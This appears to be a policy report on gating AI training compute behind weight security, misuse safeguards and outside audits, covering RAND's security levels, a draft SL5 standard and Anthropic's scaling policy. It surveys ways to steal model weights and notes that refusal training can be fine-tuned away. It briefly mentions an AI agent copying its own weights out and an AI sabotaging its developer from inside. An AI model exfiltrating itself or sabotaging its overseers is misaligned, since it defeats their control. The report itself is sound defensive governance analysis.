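# Weight security and misuse safeguards as conditions for training larger AI models

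## What it means to make more training compute depend on protections

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of computer chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A leading model's weights are a file terabytes in size, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

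Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Engineers write it as a power of ten, so a run of 10^26 operations is ten times the size of one of 10^25. Compute is attractive to regulators because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before there is a model to test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and updating it over time. Updates are needed because better training methods keep reducing the compute required for a given ability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that for language models, this requirement halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a run of fixed size can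 do what would have taken nearly three times as much compute a year earlier.

A compute gate is a rule that bars a developer from training with more compute than such a threshold until it meets stated conditions. The conditions here are security that would stop thieves from copying the model's weights, safeguards that would stop users from misusing the model, and confirmation from outside auditors that both work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches such a system for the United States. Companies would tell the government how they protect their weights and training runs, and the required protections could become stricter as models became more capable. The largest training runs would have to stop if they violated the rules.

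An if-then commitment is closely related to the gate. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. Its example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person without expertise a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Training a model requires storing it, so the commitment already limits training, and the Carnegie Endowment accepts that it probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

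An if-then commitment takes effect when a test gives a certain result, while a compute gate takes effect at a set amount of training compute. Test results have proved hard to interpret. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, adopted an if-then policy in September 2023. Two and a half years later, it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it was unsure whether they had passed them (Anthropic, 2026). More powerful models arrived before longer studies could produce results. A compute gate avoids this uncertainty but delays some training runs that would have turned out to be harmless.

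### What a test of the current model misses

If a gate required only that the developer's current model pass its safety tests, a good result would partly reflect safeguards that work only while the model runs on the developer's own machines. A classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and answers, blocks those it flags as dangerous. Staff watch for abuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards.

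Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This safeguard stays with the weights if they are stolen, but a thief can soon remove it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers have removed such safeguards by retraining a model on relatively few examples, leaving its capabilities intact. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and concluded that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Magic, one of the twelve, acknowledges this in its own policy.

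A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, by the US research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements. The first is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The second is the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and both models also required research.

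The developer also can't get a stolen copy back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a company deliberately publishes its weights, hosting sites can later take the model down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. The same is true of a stolen copy, except that its holder has no customers or reputation to protect. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed case of theft was known as of December 2025. This offers little reassurance, since an intelligence service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

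### When each protection has to be ready

During a training run, engineers regularly save the partly trained weights so that they don't lose their work in a crash. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a model someone could run. The risk of theft therefore begins partway through training, before the final tests and well before release.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that training a model is harder to reverse than deploying it. A developer can stop misuse by withdrawing a model from the public or barring its own staff from using it, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist, even if nobody trains them further. Deleting them, which Anthropic's policy at one time listed as a last resort, throws away the whole investment and does nothing about a copy already taken. METR therefore advises developers to secure their weights before they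 build more powerful models, which is the central idea of the gate. The same security also guards against another risk METR raises, that an AI agent pursuing goals nobody intended might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

Deployment safeguards matter from the moment anyone can use the model, and the first users are employees and contractors. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An employee with a grievance or a cause could do harm in that time, and a safety test done after internal use has begun will not prevent it. A rule that counts only public release as deployment does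 not cover this period.

The policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, separates deployment safeguards from security more clearly than most. As METR quotes it, G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. The company therefore stops whichever activity the missing protection makes dangerous. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies it examined and weight security in eleven, but conditions for halting development in only eight. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight, and the company has since rewritten it. Requiring misuse safeguards before training as well would go further than G42's policy does, and people who favour conditions on training disagree about whether to require them.

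### Matching security to a model that does not exist yet

The right level of security depends on the model. RAND's scale has five levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each step up costs more and slows the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what security a company would probably need to protect a given asset against an attacker of given ability.

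Under a compute gate, the asset to protect is the next model. Matching security to that model's value to thieves means asking who would want it and what they are able to do to get it. Google DeepMind reasons this way in passages that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The company observes that models that greatly help with cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to develop even more powerful models.

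A model's value to a thief also depends largely on how far it is ahead of the models anyone can download for free. The obvious target is therefore the model from a leading developer's largest training run. Its value falls as published models catch up, so critics of costly security can fairly ask how many months of lead that security would protect.

Suppose a developer used 10^26 operations to train its last model and plans to use 10^27 for the next. Criminal gangs wanted the last model, and the developer could keep them out. It expects the next model to be so good at finding unknown software flaws that foreign intelligence services will want it. A tenth of the way through the new run, a few weeks in, the developer will have used as much compute as it did for the entire last model. From about that point, the checkpoints may be worth more to a thief than anything the developer has had to guard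 before, so security that can resist an intelligence service has to be working by then.

The company must start building its security well before training begins. Some improvements are quick, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of training methods, also advise planning such slow measures now, even if they are years from completion. The developer must therefore choose a security level from a forecast, perhaps two years before there is a model to examine. The misuse classifier is less urgent, because engineers can finish it during training, provided it works before any employee uses the model.

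A training run can produce a more capable model than its planners forecast. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists this among the events for which companies might need a contingency plan. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a buffer, with protections due once tests show that a dangerous ability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived. A gate could include a similar buffer by requiring developers to secure the next model against a somewhat stronger thief than the forecast implies. Even then, weight security would not protect the valuable methods behind the weights, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

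### Why the developer cannot be the only judge

The developer in the example has a strong incentive to conclude that it is ready, because its chips are idle while it waits and its rivals are training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the US government that American developers who invest enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risk falling behind in the race (IFP, 2025). Even an honest company in this position could overrate its defences by settling each doubtful point in its own favour, and the usual arrangement leaves it free to do that. OpenAI's framework, for instance, as METR quotes it, gives the company's leadership all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

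This is why the third element is an outside audit, carried out by an auditor the developer does not control. The word "audit" alone does not imply that independence, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to internal reviews as well as independent ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the long-run success of if-then commitments probably depends on a supply of qualified external auditors, together with regulation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, is more reserved, saying that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. That is right about the daily work, because an auditor cannot run a company's security for it. Under a gate, though, the auditor's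 finding would do much more than complement internal processes, because it would decide whether the training run goes ahead.

The audit would have to cover both misuse safeguards and weight security. Outside experts test the safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the model, and they test security by looking for a way to reach the weights. Even a long list of working controls is limited evidence that the weights are secure, since a single weakness can dramatically worsen overall security, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to declare their AIs safe, and doubts that it is easy to build an institution that can withstand the pressure. Giving outsiders deep access also increases the number of people a thief could bribe or hack.

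A company policy or a law can mention weight security, misuse safeguards and audits and still let a very large training run begin with none of them working. It may require security that stops criminals when the likely thief is a state. It may also set the deadline at public release, months after the first useful checkpoint, or rely on the developer's word. The same three questions therefore apply to each case: what protection did the developer need, when did it have to be in place, and who checked it?

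## RAND's five security levels and the standard for the highest one

A rule requiring developers to secure their weights has to specify which thieves the security must stop. The usual reference is RAND's five-level scale, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both cited in their safety policies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale after AI companies had begun to promise security in proportion to the danger of their models. The companies had not yet worked out which measures this would require, and outsiders had no common way to judge whether a company's measures were enough.

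The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team used the interviews and published sources to list ways to steal weights. A technique qualified if someone had demonstrably used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then rated how feasible each technique would be for attackers with different resources and debated the provisional ratings in workshops. The team sorted protective measures into five levels, according to which attackers made each measure necessary.

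### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND groups 38 attack vectors (techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights) into nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Another category covers techniques specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers.

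The remaining categories go beyond conventional hacking. Attackers can tap cables or pick up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. They can enter the building, in extreme cases with soldiers. They can tamper with equipment or software before a supplier delivers it. They can also bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own agent hired.

Attackers are known to have used most of these techniques. One example in RAND's benchmark report (2024) is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the vendor had released a fix. Some of the tools are also cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

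Defences against one category of attack are often useless against another. Strict password rules don't prevent bribery, and door guards can't stop a software update that an attacker has tampered with at the supplier. RAND therefore warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND divides attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access they can bring to a single operation. OC5's budget is a million times OC1's. The table lists these resources and RAND's estimates of the chance that one operation would succeed with each of two techniques.

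| Attacker | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Getting an agent hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Months | $1 million | 60–80% | Up to 20% |
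| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | Over 80% | 40–60% |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker has not discovered, so no update fixes it. An amateur with $1,000 and a few days has at most a one-in-five chance of finding such a flaw and using it to get closer to the weights. A lone professional has a somewhat better chance. Ten professionals with several months and $1 million will probably succeed, and a state agency very probably will.

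The rating cannot rise any further from there, but states also have a ready supply of zero-days, which RAND rates separately. Nevo and colleagues give a criminal syndicate a 20 to 40 percent chance of being able to draw on such a supply, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 percent. If a company finds and closes one flaw, it may set the syndicate back by months, while a state can switch to another flaw the same day.

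Getting an agent hired is nearly out of reach for anyone but a state. The same is true of nine of the 38 techniques by RAND's ratings, although its text gives the count as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. States also have a much wider choice of techniques. RAND gives 20 techniques its top rating, a better than 80 percent chance of success, for the most capable attackers, but only two for criminal syndicates and insiders.

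These percentages assume an average technology company with only basic security, plus the particular defence a technique targets, if there is one. Success means a useful step towards the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps. Each rating covers a single operation, so a technique with a 30 percent chance of working has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

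### What each level would probably stop

Each security level is meant to stop the category of attacker with the same number, so a company at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

A company can reach SL1 largely by using good commercial products properly. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, have access only to what their work requires, and install updates reasonably often. The weights are stored in a cloud provider's data centre. RAND advises companies at this stage not to build their own security tools, because doing so would be more likely to add flaws than remove them. These measures stop amateurs and attackers who pick targets on the internet at random, but a competent professional who targets the company can still get in.

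SL2 is meant to stop an individual professional attacker, as well as skilled groups that are not making a special effort. A company at this level keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and encrypts them whenever they move. It logs every sensitive interaction, hires outsiders to review its security and rewards people who report flaws. Most of this is industry best practice, and the hard part is applying it everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

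At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already have a zero-day or a staff badge, so it leaves as little as possible to attack. Researchers work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Decoy systems, called honeypots, help reveal intruders. The company hires an elite outside team to attack it, with access to its designs and code, and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so that they stay protected if one layer fails. This should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, but leaves the company exposed to an intelligence agency.

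SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by such agencies. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. A company at SL4 no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and confidential computing, a set of chip features, protects the weights even while the model is running. The company has four independent layers of security, vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and has a security team that can find zero-days. A state could still get through if it made the theft one of its top few priorities.

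RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, while systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" theirs. At SL5, a company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, supervises everyone who goes near them, and protects them as strongly as the US government protects its most sensitive secrets. It buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or makes its own, and it has eight independent layers of security.

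RAND exempts weights in production use (those of a model serving customers) from its benchmark, and says that protecting them to this level needs more research. In its ratings, RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is foreign and works in secret. Protecting weights is much harder for a company whose own government is willing to use its intelligence services at home.

### What reaching a level does not prove

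RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They record what the experts it interviewed thought would be needed. Those experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

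The ratings behind the levels are also rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, some answered in words or ranges, and the RAND team settled on what it calls a conceptual centre of mass. The ratings may overstate how well defences would hold. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know of never became public, and attackers presumably have techniques that nobody outside their agencies has thought of. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have all suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security.

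Even a company with every measure on the SL4 list may have a weakness that only a trial attack would reveal. RAND includes such trials in its benchmarks from SL2 upwards, and at SL4 it wants testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. If ten testers fail after a month, that shows the company can withstand something like OC3, but it is weak evidence that the company could withstand a thousand specialists working for years.

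The scale is also limited to the theft or copying of weights. A company at SL5 could still have poor safeguards against misuse by its own customers, and RAND's analysis does not cover an intruder who sabotages a model without taking it.

### A draft standard for SL5

Engineers could not build directly from RAND's account of SL5, which is a list of aims and measures. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn it into a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026, with contributions from AI companies, data centre operators and former government officials. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but this does not imply endorsement. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch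 to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds what a particular setting needs, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses for itself. The overlay emphasises operations involving protected models and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to hold the highest level of internal clearance.

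The overlay covers 43 controls in ten families. Nearly half concern the supply chain or the protection of systems and communications. The draft includes only measures that take a long time to prepare, so it omits most of what SL5 would require. Later versions will add the rest, building on the baseline the US Defense Department uses for secret information.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from NIST's catalogue until there is a standard written for AI. It notes that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks, except in classified settings. In July 2026, NIST issued its own draft study of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop that month listed talks on the SL5 overlay and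 on a "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). RAND did not intend its levels as a standard in 2024, but at least two of them are now being turned into standards.

The SL5 draft would put model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Computers could handle the protected weights directly only inside parts of that network called weight enclaves. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

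The speed limit on outgoing data is a safeguard in case isolation fails. Nevo and colleagues gave a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting into a network cut off from the outside world. A speed limit makes theft slow even if nobody notices the intruder. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets one megabit per second out of the enclave. That is enough for thousands of words of text every second, but sending out the weights would take about six months of continuous transfer. The protection depends on the weights being far larger than the answers that researchers legitimately need. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this condition and have not yet decided where to set the limit.

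Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed strongly about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely effective and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

### Buildings, chips and staff

In 2024 RAND suggested that the security measures needed to defend against the most capable states might take about five years to develop and put in place. The draft SL5 standard shows which work would take that time.

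The buildings must follow the rules for rooms in which US officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, windows are forbidden except where safety codes require them, and every entrance has two interlocking doors. Because computers leak information through radio signals and their power supply, the shell needs shielding and its own power conditioning. The racks holding the protected models need further shielding that reduces emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Adding all this to a finished data centre would be difficult, so a company must plan for it before construction starts.

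The chips also take years to develop. Under the draft, an AI chip must keep the weights hidden from the computer that houses it, even if an attacker controls that computer. It must also encrypt whatever it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a chip's design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not yet meet the requirement because they rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory. Commercial chipmakers also do not design against physical attack. An AI company that wants suitable chips in 2029 therefore needs to start negotiating with manufacturers well before then.

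Staffing is the third long-term problem. The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A company needs enough vetted people to run a data centre under these rules, and it has to vet them without a government's powers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks can be good enough against a determined foreign state.

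Because of these lead times, the same compute gate could delay one company much longer than another. Suppose a government required SL5 for any training run above 10^27 operations. A company that started preparing only when it reached the gate could wait for years, while one that had already built the facilities and bought the chips might wait six months. The government, like the developer, would have to choose the required security level from a forecast. If it announced the level late, companies facing a wait of several years would press hard for a lower one. Milestones such as a shielded building under construction or a signed order for suitable chips would let the government check progress long before the gate.

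Even six months may be too slow. In the example from the previous section, the new model becomes worth stealing a few weeks into training, so a company would have to start switching to SL5 several months before training starts. The task force's timetable is also tight by its own account. Its main reason for wanting SL5 is the approach of AI that can do AI research without human help, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

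SL5 might also limit the size of the training run directly. Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility, and the draft does not allow a network connection between enclaves. People would carry large data transfers between sites on encrypted drives. Training across several sites requires constant data exchange, so it may be infeasible or need very different methods. Without a workable method, a company under an SL5 rule could train only models that a single site could handle.

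### The cost to research, and whether SL5 is achievable

RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. It gives no figure for the loss, and its experts' estimates differed widely. They argued most about measures that would slow work, hamper collaboration or change a company's culture.

The SL5 draft shows more clearly what would be lost. A researcher in a protected area would have no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Inside an enclave, all code would need testing and signing before it ran, so researchers couldn't write a few lines and run them to see what happens, as they do in much AI research. Data from outside would wait in a separate area for screening. People with the most access would have to accept monitoring of their work, tell the company about their travel and follow restrictions after they left.

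The draft tries to limit the worst of this to the enclaves. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI systems could run experimental code that nobody had fully reviewed, inside confined environments. Studies that do not need the protected weights could stay outside the enclaves. RAND likewise thinks that well-designed interfaces would let many people use a model without being able to copy it. That would ease one of the sharpest disputes among its experts, over whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The cost depends largely on how much research would still need direct access, which is hard to know in advance.

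In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its main concern was models connected to the internet, which it thought nobody could yet defend against the most capable states. The task force avoids this problem by designing for a model that does research inside the company and has no outside connection. Such a model could be very valuable if AI comes to do most AI research. A company that sold access to the same model could not use this solution without keeping the weights somewhere less secure.

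RAND's measures give some reason for optimism because they need no new science, and governments have decades of experience with many of them. The task force also sees its worst obstacles as problems of timing that an early start can solve. But the draft leaves important problems open. An attacker could hide material in training data that corrupts a model or makes it leak secrets, and Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also do not know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

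On this evidence, a company could probably build most of what the draft describes by the end of the decade if it began now and had government help with vetting. It is much less certain that the result would stop a top-priority operation, and no one has rebutted the experts who think nothing would. Outsiders might also find it hard to judge, because the draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings and leaves open whether such a certificate gives any meaningful assurance.

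### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper. A thief who cannot get a model's weights may try to steal these instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such insights, in the same nine categories. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are new. Several of the new ones exist because people can pass on an idea without copying a file. For example, a spy can draw it out of a researcher in conversation, read it over someone's shoulder or get it from a former employee.

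Weights are easier to defend than ideas because they are huge and a company can keep them in a few places. An important idea may fit in a few sentences, so limiting outgoing data would not prevent its theft. It may exist in code, internal documents, presentations and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. Many engineers need to know it to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes work it out from how a finished model behaves. The most valuable ideas do not tend to be the hardest to steal. For example, the attention mechanism used in nearly all of today's language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

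The experts were most worried about the security risk from people. They also judged that even amateurs could succeed with some attack techniques, because these exploit careless mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

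RAND proposes compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have the whole of it. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme to detect insider threats. For ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. They expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions would affect daily conversation as well as access to a few machines.

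The insight levels are separate from the security levels for weights, and add to them, so a company can choose a different level for each. It might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights. Whether that choice is reasonable depends on the thief. Anyone who can run a model can use stolen weights immediately, even a group that could never train one. A stolen method is useful for many future models, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train them, or to a thief who can sell it to such a buyer. A compute gate that required strong security only for weights could therefore keep a dangerous model from terrorists but do much less to stop a rival state from building its own.

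## Anthropic's promise to pause training until safeguards were ready, and its withdrawal

The closest precedent for a compute gate is Anthropic's promise in September 2023 to stop building more capable models if its security and safeguards fell behind. The promise stayed in its policy for almost two and a half years, during which Anthropic met one demanding security standard. Anthropic withdrew the promise before specifying the next standard, which would have had to protect against state attackers.

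### The 2023 promise

Anthropic called the document its Responsible Scaling Policy and modeled its structure on US rules for biological laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. ASL-2, the second of its AI Safety Levels, applied to the models Anthropic had at the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

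Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the procedures required at the relevant safety level. Scaling meant making models more capable by any means, including more compute or better algorithms. In that respect the promise was broader than a limit on training compute alone, which would still let a company improve its models through better training methods.

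For each level, Anthropic had to have security measures in place before it trained or stored a model of that level, and safeguards against misuse in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Anthropic only sketched the requirements for ASL-4. Stealing a model should be prohibitively costly for states, even with help from many employees and the model itself, and external audits should back up the company's claims. Anthropic thought meeting these requirements would probably take new research and several years of planning. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

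To keep the promise, Anthropic had to notice in time that a model was approaching ASL-3. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. It also aimed for tests that would give a warning when a model was still at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If that level were 600 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 100. A test at 99 units would give no warning, and the next test, at 396, would give it late but still well short of 600.

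If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would put it in place and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the tests had been too conservative, it could write new ones, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

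The 2023 text made few allowances for what rivals did. Anthropic would judge a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, not against what other companies' models made possible, because that comparison could start a race to the bottom. Anthropic envisaged substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.

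When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if scaling outran the necessary safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its own policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part.

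### What version 2 required when security was missing

After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not followed every detail of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to give the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three.

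The new version also shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic, which now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve interim measures if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and the company could not meet it at once. These measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, had to give the same level of assurance as the standard. If interim measures were also impossible, Anthropic would delete the weights.

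Meanwhile, Anthropic would not train any other model of equal or greater ability. It would compare each model in training with the one that needed the standard. If the new model reached the same effective compute, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It would also have to establish that the standard was sufficient for the new model. The existing model's effective compute would therefore have capped all new training. This was very nearly a compute gate, although a capability test, not a fixed amount of compute, would have triggered it.

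A footnote allowed training to continue once the required security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished. G42's policy makes the same distinction. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the company was ready, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. About once a year, a third party would review whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether the protections worked.

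By this time the exception for rivals was much wider. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on if-then commitments had suggested a similar escape clause for early voluntary policies.

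### Which thieves the ASL-3 Security Standard covered

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights. It left itself much freedom in how to do this, but it needed an analysis of likely attacks, access controls, checks on hardware and software suppliers, monitoring with traps for intruders, and plans for audits. It expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security.

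The standard covered hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and state programmes that use common techniques against many targets. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In 2023, by contrast, the company had promised that not even states could steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense.

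Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for the main danger the standard addressed, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from guidance that would help someone with an undergraduate science degree. But a state might want the model for espionage or for its own AI research. If the weights later leaked from that state, people without expertise could get them.

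On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard again. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. It counted insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had continuing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees with no such access.

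Anthropic explained the change in a log reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from someone stealing the weights, which relatively few employees could do. Its scenario for automated AI research generally involved an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

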